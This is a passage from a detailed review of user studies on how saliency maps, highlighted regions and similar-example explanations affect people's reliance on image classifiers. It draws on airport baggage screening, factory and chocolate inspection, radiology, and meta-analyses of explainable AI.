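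| Share of outputs predicted | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary images, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial images, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Saliency maps helped people predict the classifier's errors much more than examples did, and reduced their accuracy less when it was right. Adding examples to maps did not help. People were worse at predicting correct outputs with examples, even carefully chosen ones, than with no explanation, which contradicts the idea that examples reliably confirm that an output is correct.

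This experiment is also better evidence that maps give people information about particular errors. Maps helped significantly more with errors on natural adversarial images than with the other kind of error, probably because the classifier tends to rely on odd features in those images. If maps only made people more suspicious in general, they should have helped equally with both kinds. Still, people with maps anticipated only about half of the errors on natural adversarial images, no better than choosing between the two labels at random.

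### Maps on similar training images

A saliency map of the image being judged can reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) withheld that map to test whether people could learn from maps of other images. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images.

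People with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the outputs, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The maps also changed what people thought the network used. Parts of the animal that a map could highlight, such as its ears or legs, made up 84% of the features named by people with maps, compared with 55% for people without them, who more often mentioned the background or colour. Focusing on these parts may sometimes mislead people, because a property of the whole image, such as poor contrast, can cause an error without appearing in any map.

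Errors remained hard to predict. Across all groups, people predicted 79.4% of correct detections but only 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of misses. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on 43% of the photographs. For the map group, the researchers report somewhat higher rates for errors, 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses, which would mean that the maps helped almost entirely by improving predictions of errors. But they warn that they did not design the study to compare types of output.

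Saliency maps of missed animals usually highlighted very little, because the network had detected little evidence of them. The cat and horse experiment does not show whether seeing similar images helped, because every participant saw them.

### Features that similar images share

Groups of similar images can also show which features a classifier ignores. For example, the images a classifier treats as alike should show people at similar distances from a railway track if it uses that distance, and at varied distances if it doesn't. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people draw such conclusions by asking 59 people to evaluate a simulated AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not.

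Participants first judged whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw five images that supposedly activated the AI similarly, and rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. The researchers varied whether the five images matched the original in features relevant to danger (the person's distance from the track, direction and action) and in the background, which was irrelevant.

| Feature | Rating when all five images matched | Rating when the images varied |
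|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 (not significant) |

People rated the AI lower when it seemed to ignore a relevant distinction, but not when it seemed to rely on the background. When the images varied in distance, people gave higher ratings if the backgrounds matched. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, although an instruction video had warned everyone that overly similar images could mean the AI would fail in new situations.

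Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have rated how relevant the features were to danger, rather than what the images revealed about the AI. Either way, the result points to a risk with similar instances. If a baggage classifier relied on clutter that often surrounds knives, the similar instances shown would share that clutter, and the resemblance might reassure officers. The study collected ratings after people had judged the decision, so it does not show that the explanations improved prediction or changed compliance.

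### From prediction to acceptance

Predicting an output and deciding whether to accept it require different knowledge. Someone who recognises every object but always expects the classifier to be right would score 33% in the 2021 experiment. If shown the outputs, the same person would accept every correct one and reject every wrong one, because they would see that a barn labelled "flagpole" is mislabelled. Conversely, an officer might be able to tell from a saliency map that the classifier has reported a wrench, but not whether the object is one. Prediction is most useful before an output appears, for example in deciding which kinds of bag to leave to the classifier.

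In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from predicting an AI's answers carry over to making decisions with its help. A simulated AI judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. It explained its answer with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own.

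| Correct answers | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results on the prediction task favored neither explanation. In the decision task, people accepted 37% of the AI's wrong answers when shown similar meals and 52% when shown ingredients, a significant difference. Most people preferred the similar meals when predicting and the ingredient list when deciding. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the results differed because people cannot predict an AI without studying its explanation, but can largely ignore the explanation when making a decision.

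*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found similar results in a small study of seven radiology residents and a medical student, who looked at chest radiographs. Given maps and examples, they correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis of a collapsed lung on six of eight images on average. Later they saw the diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it after 72% of correct diagnoses and 39% of wrong ones, and adding examples to the maps made no reliable difference. Once they could see the diagnosis, their own reading of the image mattered most, and when they certified the AI after a wrong diagnosis, they usually explained that they agreed with it.

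The prediction experiments therefore support only part of the baggage result. In both settings, people were more alert to errors with maps than with examples. But in the 2021 experiment, maps also made people doubt correct outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues found that people with maps and people without explanations did not differ significantly in overall agreement. Being generally suspicious also helps more when two-thirds of the outputs are wrong than when 3 of 39 are.

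The results for examples are even harder to apply to the baggage display. Bayesian teaching showed people examples from both candidate categories, while the baggage display showed examples only from the category the AI had named. The finding that examples from two categories did little to reveal errors doesn't explain why examples from one category would make people accept more errors.

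## Factory and airport inspection with highlighted regions alone

Electronics workers at a Siemens factory accepted more of an AI's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones when a heatmap showed the location of suspected defects. Radiologists with a similar display also accepted more correct outputs, but they caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report both experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The experiments show the effect of adding a heatmap to an AI's output, but neither included similar instances, so they don't show whether examples would have helped more.

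### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

In the factory experiment, 48 workers each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

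In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest radiographs, seven of which showed one or more lesions. They too saw a score, with or without a heatmap.

| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
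| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. It gives the few defective boards as much weight as the many faultless ones. For radiologists, it averages the shares of images with and without lesions that they classified correctly.

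Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI did alone (82.0% against 92.9%), so they must have approved some boards that it had correctly flagged. A low score does not show where the defect is, and a worker who cannot find one within a few seconds may decide that the AI is wrong. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and it did not slow the work down, since both groups took about five seconds per board.

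The result for wrong outputs appears to rest on only five of the 200 boards, since the AI's published accuracy implies two misses and three false alarms. The percentages in the table are consistent with 26 workers with heatmaps accepting 4 of 130 wrong outputs, and 22 workers without heatmaps accepting 15 of 110. The difference is statistically significant, but everyone judged the same five errors, and heatmaps might expose other errors less clearly.

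Senoner and colleagues also gave both groups a picture of a faultless board, as Siemens normally does, so workers could compare a highlighted spot with the same spot on a good board. This picture is also an example, but it shows what the product should look like instead of supporting the AI's output. The experiment tested the heatmap only with this picture, and the heatmap might help less on its own.

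The benefit did not depend much on experience. The workers had been in their jobs for almost 14 years on average, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the task with members of the public, the gain was 6.3 points.

Heatmaps helped the factory workers tell correct outputs from wrong ones, but mainly made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI. The radiologists' acceptance of correct outputs rose by about 10 percentage points and their acceptance of wrong ones by about 7, though Senoner and colleagues give a significance test only for the first change. The gap between the two rates grew only from 30 points to 33, compared with 80 to 96 for the factory workers.

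Greater willingness to agree was still useful, because the radiologists had been overriding the AI too often. In 40 of its 45 correct outputs, the AI had judged that there was no lesion. The published averages imply that radiologists without heatmaps reported a lesion in about 32% of the lesion-free images, and radiologists with heatmaps in about 23%. The AI alone did so in 7%. Both groups of radiologists found the same share of lesions, which was higher than the AI's 71%, so the heatmaps reduced false alarms without making the radiologists miss more lesions overall.

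The difference between the two experiments probably has to do with how easily people can check a highlighted spot. Circuit boards of one type are nearly identical, so a missing component is obvious to anyone who looks in the right place. A faint shadow on a lung may or may not be a lesion, and highlighting it doesn't show which.

### Boxes on the right and the wrong chocolate bar

Such clear benefits are not typical. In the 68 user studies reviewed in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, explanations often had no effect or even did harm. One reason is that a highlight can be wrong even when the AI's output is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this case separately from cases where the output was wrong.

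Participants acted as inspectors in a chocolate factory. In each trial they read whether the AI had classified a mould as faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to examine a picture of the mould, which held 81 bars, and give their own answer. In half of the experiment they saw only the AI's output, and in the other half a small red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers set all the outputs and placed the boxes by hand.

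Thirty people, recruited through a university, took part in the first experiment and thirty others in the second. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some much easier to see than others, such as air bubbles. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind to see, and evenly lit moulds.

The AI's output was correct for 80% of the moulds. This includes the 10% with misplaced boxes, where the AI rightly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar elsewhere. (Müller and colleagues give the reliability as 70% because they count these as errors.) There were only two possible answers, so the published error rates convert directly into acceptance rates:

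| AI output | Accepted in experiment 1, without → with boxes | Accepted in experiment 2, without → with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm, box on the fault | 80.7% → 95.0% | 67.3% → 98.1% |
| Correct alarm, box on an intact bar | 82.8% → 72.6% | 70.7% → 45.9% |
| False alarm | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| Correct clearance (never a box) | 98.1% → 98.9% | 97.2% → 97.8% |
| Miss (never a box) | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |

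Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. A box on the fault made people more likely to accept a correct alarm, and a box in the wrong place made them less likely to. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the faults were harder to find.

Boxes also made people faster. In the first experiment, the average decision took 1.6 seconds with boxes and 1.9 seconds without them. In the second, it took 2.2 seconds with boxes and 3.4 seconds without them. Most of the time saved was on moulds where the box marked the fault and on false alarms.

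The mistakes with misplaced boxes are under-reliance on the AI, since accepting all of these alarms without looking would have been correct. Participants seem to have checked the box, found intact chocolate and concluded that the alarm was false. When the alarm was in fact false, this shortcut saved up to a second and caused no additional errors. But a box with no fault in it looks the same whether the AI has raised a false alarm or has detected a real fault somewhere else.

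Müller and colleagues point out that people would not reason this way about other images. If a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" but highlighted the grass, nobody would conclude that the animal was not a dog. They suggest that participants may not have known that a correct output can come with a wrong explanation. Alternatively, participants may have been saving effort, because a tiny fracture among 81 bars is much harder to spot than a dog. The second suggestion fits the finding that the effect was larger when faults were harder to spot.

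People shown boxes overlooked about as many faults when the box was misplaced (54%) as when the AI missed the fault altogether (51%), so an alarm with a misplaced box did not help them find the fault.

### How often highlights have to be right

In the second experiment, a box on the fault raised acceptance of correct alarms by 30.8 points, and a misplaced box lowered it by 24.8 points. If q is the share of correct alarms whose box is in the right place, boxes raise acceptance of correct alarms overall when 30.8q is greater than 24.8(1 − q), or when q is above 0.45. The figures from the first experiment give a threshold of 0.42.

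In both experiments q was 0.82, so boxes were a clear net benefit. They raised acceptance of all correct alarms from about 81% to 91% in the first experiment and from about 68% to 89% in the second.

Computed maps may come much closer to the break-even point. In Miao and colleagues' baggage tests, the maps peaked in the right place only half to two-thirds of the time. The comparison is rough, because a map covers more of the image than a small box, and people would probably learn to discount highlights that were often wrong. But gains from good highlights and losses from bad ones could partly cancel out, which may be why saliency maps made no significant difference to overall agreement in the baggage experiment.

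Misplaced highlights also occur in real inspection systems. DTU Compute's *How can you trust an AI model if you do not understand* (2025) describes a doctoral project at the Technical University of Denmark on programs that look for damaged or diseased grain. Their heatmaps often marked both correct and incorrect areas, and the programs often focused on irrelevant details such as shadows.

Developers may not notice such problems, because they seldom test for them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises most papers in the field for showing that a heatmap marks "the right region" without checking whether the marked pixels influence the output. Both properties matter to an inspector. A heatmap can mark a shadow because the classifier relied on it, or because the map is unfaithful and the classifier actually found the defect. In the second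 case, an inspector who rejects the alarm because of the map lets a defective product through.

### What inspectors look at

Müller and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements to find out why they overlooked faults. The table gives the share of moulds on which participants looked at the fault at least once.

| AI output | Experiment 1, without → with boxes | Experiment 2, without → with boxes |
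|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm, box on the fault | 86% → 98% | 74% → 94% |
| Correct alarm, box on an intact bar | 86% → 76% | 75% → 54% |
| Miss (never a box) | 84% → 84% | 69% → 68% |

A misplaced box drew people's attention away from the fault. In the second experiment, they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. Most of their extra mistakes therefore probably came from never looking at the fault, rather than from seeing it and judging it harmless.

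People took about as long to decide with a misplaced box as without one, because they spent some of the time examining the box itself. Decision times alone would therefore not have shown that they searched the mould less thoroughly.

Few participants stopped searching completely. After finding an empty box, participants ranged gradually from those who searched only briefly to those who searched for a long time, so the average effect of a misplaced box does not reliably predict what any one inspector will do.

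When the AI cleared a sound mould, people also approved it slightly faster (by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds) in the half of the experiment where alarms came with boxes, although the screen for a cleared mould looked the same in both halves. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box was reassuring. That would be dangerous if it also led people to accept faulty moulds that the AI had cleared. In the second experiment, people accepted more of these in the half with boxes (50.9% against 43.1%), but the difference was not significant, and they looked at the missed faults equally often in both halves.

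The shape of a mark can change how strongly it holds attention. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues that compared ways of marking a suspicious area on a medical image. A full circle helped people find tumours inside the marked area more than a dashed circle or two vertical bars did, but it also made them worst at finding tumours outside it.

A small study of maintenance decisions in textile fibre production found a similar shift of attention. In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), from the research company Pro2Future and the university in Linz, Austria, tracked the gaze of ten people. Each person made 20 decisions with an AI's output and the data behind it, and some also had a saliency map.

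People with maps looked less at the input data and trusted the AI more than people without them. Map users' decisions were also slightly closer to those of experts. Azadi and colleagues ask whether the additional trust might be a problem, but ten people are too few to answer that. Some of the shift in gaze is also unavoidable, since people spend some of their time looking at the map.

### Standards for an acceptable product

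In the chocolate and circuit-board experiments, every product was either faulty or not, but inspectors often have to make less definite judgements, such as whether a flawed chocolate bar is good enough to sell. Müller and Knoll (2025), in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, tested whether a heatmap changes that judgement. Participants saw pictures of chocolate bars that all had a fault, decided whether to keep or discard each one, and rated how severe the fault was. For half of the decisions, a heatmap showed which areas had led an AI to judge the bar faulty.

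The researchers expected heatmaps to make people discard more chocolate. On average they had no effect, but with heatmaps people discarded more bars if the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer if it was smaller and more conspicuous.

A possible reason is that a heatmap makes all faults look more alike. It gives a large, faint discolouration a vivid outline and may cover part of a small, striking crack. Müller and colleagues mention that boxes do not hide what they mark when explaining why they used them in the earlier experiments.

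Both effects appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original picture. This suggests showing the original beside or before the heatmap as a precaution. But participants chose whether to look at the original, so those who skipped it may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

These decisions have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show over-reliance. It does show that if the number of rejected products changes after a factory introduces heatmaps, inspectors may be applying a different standard to the same faults rather than finding more or fewer of them.

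### Frames around harmless objects that resemble threats

In the chocolate experiments, boxes did not make people accept more false alarms. Müller and colleagues' explanation is that intact chocolate contains nothing that looks like a fault. A suitcase, by contrast, can hold many harmless objects that could be mistaken for weapons. In *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues varied how much a wrongly marked object looked like a threat.

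The participants, 120 psychology students, searched for guns and knives in 256 greyscale X-rays of cabin bags, half of which contained one. A simulated detector drew a red frame around any object it classified as a threat. One group saw plausible false alarms, such as a frame around a suitcase roller support that looked rather like a gun, while the other saw implausible ones, such as a frame around a plastic box. The difference was moderate. In a pilot study, 38 other people had rated the plausible objects at 0.40 and the implausible ones at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

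| | Plausible false alarms | Implausible false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms accepted | 79.5% | 70.1% |
| Ability to tell threats from harmless bags (d′) | 2.14 | 2.57 |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

Chavaillaz and colleagues appear to have swapped the two conditions in their abstract. They write there that people complied more and performed worse when the marked objects were implausible, but the averages in their results and their own discussion contradict this. The actual result is what one would expect, because a frame around something gun-shaped is more convincing than a frame around a box.

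The acceptance rate combines true and false alarms, but the average d′ and response bias suggest that the difference came mostly from the false ones. By a rough estimate from those averages, people who saw plausible false alarms (frames around lookalikes) reported a threat in about 90% of the bags that contained one and 20% of the harmless bags. With implausible false alarms, the figures were about 87% and 7%.

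The students also accepted 82% of alarms from a detector that was right 91% of the time, but only 67% from one that was right 72% of the time. At both accuracy levels, the detector made as many misses as false alarms, so about 91% and 72% of its alarms were correct. Someone who judged every alarm correctly would have accepted those shares, so the difference is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than it seems. The comparison between plausible and implausible false alarms does not have this problem, because the two were equally frequent.

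Half of the students read beforehand that the detector might mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking threat. This warning did not improve their detection, and it made them slower to report real threats (1.6 seconds instead of 1.4). Trust ratings were the same in all groups.

Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that as detectors improve, they make fewer errors, but officers may find each one harder to reject. Better detectors should stop confusing plastic boxes with guns, so the remaining false alarms will be the ones that also look convincing to people. A highlight cannot help much with these, because it shows the officer the object that looks like a gun.

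### Frames in the wrong part of the bag

Some airports use detectors that detect only explosives. If such a detector puts a frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a knife elsewhere, the alarm is false, but the bag still needs a search. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these misplaced frames make professional screeners overlook the knife.

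They recruited 112 certified screeners from an international airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete data. Each screener inspected 534 realistic colour X-rays, with 15 seconds for each. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated detector framed 48 of the bombs for everyone and made 32 wrong alarms. The three groups differed only in where the wrong alarms fell:

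| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Misplaced frames only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Huegli and colleagues found that screeners missed more knives in the two groups with misplaced frames than in the group with false alarms only, by about 8 percentage points. For guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, the group with misplaced frames only did not differ significantly from the group with false alarms only. This agrees with the chocolate experiments, where a misplaced box did more harm when the fault was harder to see.

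The 8-point drop in the detection rate probably understates the effect of misplaced frames, because the rate covers all 32 knives and at most half of them were in bags with a misplaced frame. If detection of the other knives was unaffected, the drop for bags with misplaced frames was about 16 points in the group that saw only this kind of error. In the group that saw both kinds, only 8 knives were in such bags, so the drop would have been about 32 points.

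Huegli and colleagues suggest why misplaced frames could be more harmful in that group. Screeners who saw only misplaced frames could learn that a wrong alarm always meant there was a threat elsewhere in the bag, and so keep looking. Screeners who also saw ordinary false alarms could not rely on this. The acceptance rates support this explanation, since screeners who saw only misplaced frames accepted fewer wrong alarms than the other two groups. An alarm counted as accepted only if the screener stopped the bag and clicked on the framed object.

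All three groups accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, so the screeners did not follow the frames blindly. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs although the detector had framed only 75%, so they found at least about 10 of the 16 bombs it missed. Trust ratings were low, at about 3 on a seven-point scale, and did not differ between the groups.

Huegli and colleagues cite an earlier baggage experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which students missed most of the knives when the frame was in the wrong place. They think colour X-rays may have protected their own participants from this effect, because colour makes prohibited items easier to pick out. They also expect misplaced frames to do more harm at a real checkpoint, where only 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain a threat, even counting the test images that airports insert to keep screeners alert. In their experiment, the figure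 was 24%.

Huegli and colleagues advise sending every framed bag to a second search instead of letting screeners decide about explosives alarms. The frame's location then could not lead a screener to let a bag through. Airports would have to search more harmless bags, but Huegli and colleagues consider this manageable with existing staff if newer detectors raise false alarms on no more than about 5% of bags. Screeners would still inspect every image, because explosives detectors do not detect guns or knives and miss some bombs.

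## Reviews and meta-analyses across many tasks

Three reviews from 2024 to 2026 reach different conclusions about whether saliency maps or examples help people more. A review of studies with images found that saliency maps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation. A meta-analysis covering text, tables and images found no clear difference between kinds of explanation, and a review of medical imaging favoured examples. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the reviewers counted as an example, a task or a comparison group.

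### How often saliency maps help

In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Romy Müller, the psychologist who also led the chocolate inspection experiments, reviewed only saliency maps. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up citations, and included 68 user studies from 52 publications. Each study had to use images, compute its maps from a real neural network, measure people's performance, and compare the maps with something else. This excluded studies of hand-placed highlights, such as the boxes on radiographs and chocolate moulds. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis.

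Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation:

| Result with saliency maps | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55% |
| No effect | 33 | 70% |
| Some cost | 14 | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can appear in several rows. A study that found a large overall benefit and a small negative effect in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a negative effect. The table therefore shows only how often each result occurred at all, and Müller warns against drawing further conclusions from it.

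Some of the benefits also come from weak comparisons. Müller credits saliency maps with a benefit in four of the HIVE studies by Kim and colleagues, but these studies had no group without an explanation. People with maps had only done better than random guessing.

Most of the 68 studies measured accuracy, and only nine measured compliance, meaning how often people agreed with the AI. Müller cites several studies in which saliency maps raised agreement without making people more accurate. In one, by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a designer would want.

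### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Whether saliency maps helped depended more on the kind of task than on the kind of map. Müller separates AI-focused tasks, such as predicting the classifier's label or noticing that it relies on a caption, from image-focused tasks, in which people decide what an image shows. Among the studies Müller lists that had a baseline, saliency maps brought some benefit in about two-thirds of the AI-focused ones but only about a third of the image-focused ones.

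In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, probably because a misplaced highlight shows that the AI can fail on an image that people find easy. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the AI was right and the map pointed to something useful.

If this pattern held generally, it would be bad news for anyone hoping that saliency maps will reduce over-reliance, because accepting or rejecting a label usually means deciding what the image shows. But the evidence for the image-focused half is thin. Apart from HIVE, only five image-focused studies in the list show a benefit:

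- In two, maps served as lessons on how to tell similar categories apart.
- One was about choosing chess moves.
- One asked people to recognise fragments of images, and compared fragments selected by a map with random ones.
- One, by Sayres and colleagues, had doctors grade diabetic eye disease with an AI's help.

Only the last resembles the baggage task. Saliency maps made the doctors more accurate when the disease was present, but less accurate when it was absent because the maps led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

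The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain, as Müller acknowledges. Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 experiment, in which people said whether a classifier's label was right, counts as image-focused, but other studies that asked people to accept or reject a prediction count as AI-focused. Compliance experiments are therefore in both groups, and their results can't be firmly predicted from the pattern.

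Müller expected saliency maps to help most when people have to find something, since earlier research on visual inspection had shown that correct highlights improve detection. The review could not test this because the candidate studies compared an AI plus maps with no AI, so any benefit could have come from the AI's answer alone.

Senoner and colleagues made the right comparison in experiments that the review does not include. Heatmaps led their radiologists to accept more correct outputs but did not help them reject wrong ones, which fits Müller's pattern. The factory workers do not fit the pattern, because heatmaps also led them to accept far fewer wrong outputs.

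### Saliency maps against other explanations

In 25 of the 68 studies, researchers compared ordinary saliency maps with an extended version or another kind of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 19, better in four, and neither clearly better nor worse in two. Müller points out that many of these researchers had invented the rival method and designed the study to show its strengths.

The rival explanations also varied widely. Some were sets of several maps for one image, and others combined a map with names of visual concepts. Judging by the review's descriptions, only about six of the 25 studies compared maps directly with training examples. Examples did better in four of these, but three of the four come from the 2021 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, including the small test with 11 machine-learning researchers. Maps did better in the other two, which were Cau and colleagues' study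 of handwritten digits and the experiment by Folke, Li and colleagues on predicting a classifier's errors.

A single verdict per study can also hide opposite effects. Müller lists the dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues as favouring examples, but people accepted more wrong labels, as well as more correct ones, with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM. On over-reliance, the result therefore favours Grad-CAM.

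Müller sees the most promise in combining a saliency map, which shows where in the image the AI's evidence is, with something that shows what that evidence is, such as similar images. Müller reports that such combinations did better than maps alone in every study that tried them. However, nearly all of those tasks were about the AI, and Folke, Li and colleagues found that adding examples to maps did not help people predict errors.

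### The average effect on accuracy

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to more precise results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of decisions that were either right or wrong. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and deciding whether a mushroom was edible.

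Haag, a researcher at the University of Bamberg, excluded studies in which people predicted the AI's output. He also excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learned in one could affect the next.

The effects below are on the same scale as Cohen's d, with a small correction for sample size.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
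|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation vs no AI | about 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation vs AI without explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If people's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an AI with an explanation would raise their accuracy by about 5 points over working alone, and the explanation would account for only about 1 of those points. A study that compares people using an explained AI with unaided people can therefore report a large benefit even if the explanation contributes almost nothing.

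The true effect of adding an explanation may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its interval just included zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

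Haag then compared kinds of explanation, each against an AI without one:

| Kind of explanation | Effect on accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The interval for examples extends beyond the interval for feature-based explanations at both ends, so examples could be better, worse or about the same. Haag's conclusion that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance is therefore too strong.

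Haag's grouping of the studies also makes the comparison less clear. Haag counts the first two mushroom experiments by Leichtmann and colleagues as feature-based only, although participants saw maps and similar photographs together. When the team later separated the two, the photographs helped most, so some of the benefit credited to feature-based explanations may come from the examples.

Haag's interpretation draws on cognitive fit theory, the idea that people perform better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. This resembles Müller's argument that saliency maps help when people need to know location. Haag's interpretation is plausible, but the meta-analysis does not test it because Haag did not measure fit in any of the studies.

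### What average accuracy leaves out

Most results in the meta-analysis were consistent with the same small gain. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, the average stayed at about 0.10, and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Similar changes in accuracy can still come from very different behaviour.

The invented explanation at the start of this reference doubled over-reliance, but it raised accuracy by 1.6 points with the better AI and lowered it by 0.8 points with the weaker one. The average is a gain of 0.4 points, which looks like no effect. A meta-analysis of compliance would have to pool the two acceptance rates separately, but many studies do not report them.

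Comparison groups also differ. Haag notes that some groups without an explanation saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw its confidence. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, even the group without an explanation saw sample photographs, so adding nearest neighbours may have had less effect than it would for people who had no examples.

### Examples in medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used feature-based methods such as heatmaps, and 11 used example-based methods. The researchers conclude that example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results. They suggest that examples lead clinicians to actively compare alternatives, while heatmaps lead to passive viewing.

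But most of these examples were not similar instances. The review's table of methods lists the following under "example-based":

| Method | Studies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 5 | Changes to the input that would alter the AI's answer |
| Influence functions | 2 | Training images that most affected the output |
| ProtoPNet | 2 | Typical parts of training images |
| Prototype-based concept explanations | 1 | Typical examples of a visual concept |

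Retrieved similar cases do not appear in the table. Ud Din and colleagues describe results for them from only one study, in which Cabitza and colleagues showed similar cases to 16 readers and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Lamy and colleagues' case-based system for breast cancer may be a second study of this kind, but Ud Din and colleagues do not discuss its results.

The largest example-based study, by Mertes and colleagues, had 118 participants, who preferred counterfactuals to two kinds of saliency map. A neural network generated the counterfactual images, so participants did not see similar cases from the training data. They were also not medical experts, although the review is about clinicians. The measures that Ud Din and colleagues list are questionnaires about matters such as satisfaction and trust. The baggage and radiograph experiments showed that such questionnaires predict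 behaviour poorly.

Evidence on over-reliance is even scarcer. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong outputs, and two found that they did. Both came from Cabitza's group. One was the study with 16 readers. In the other, 10 participants saw arguments for and against a diagnosis.

In contrast, a third study by Gallée and colleagues found that prototypes and scores for visual attributes made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Ud Din and colleagues cite this result as evidence against feature-based methods, although their table lists the prototype method, ProtoPNet, as example-based. Counting the result under example-based methods would make the findings on those methods less consistent.

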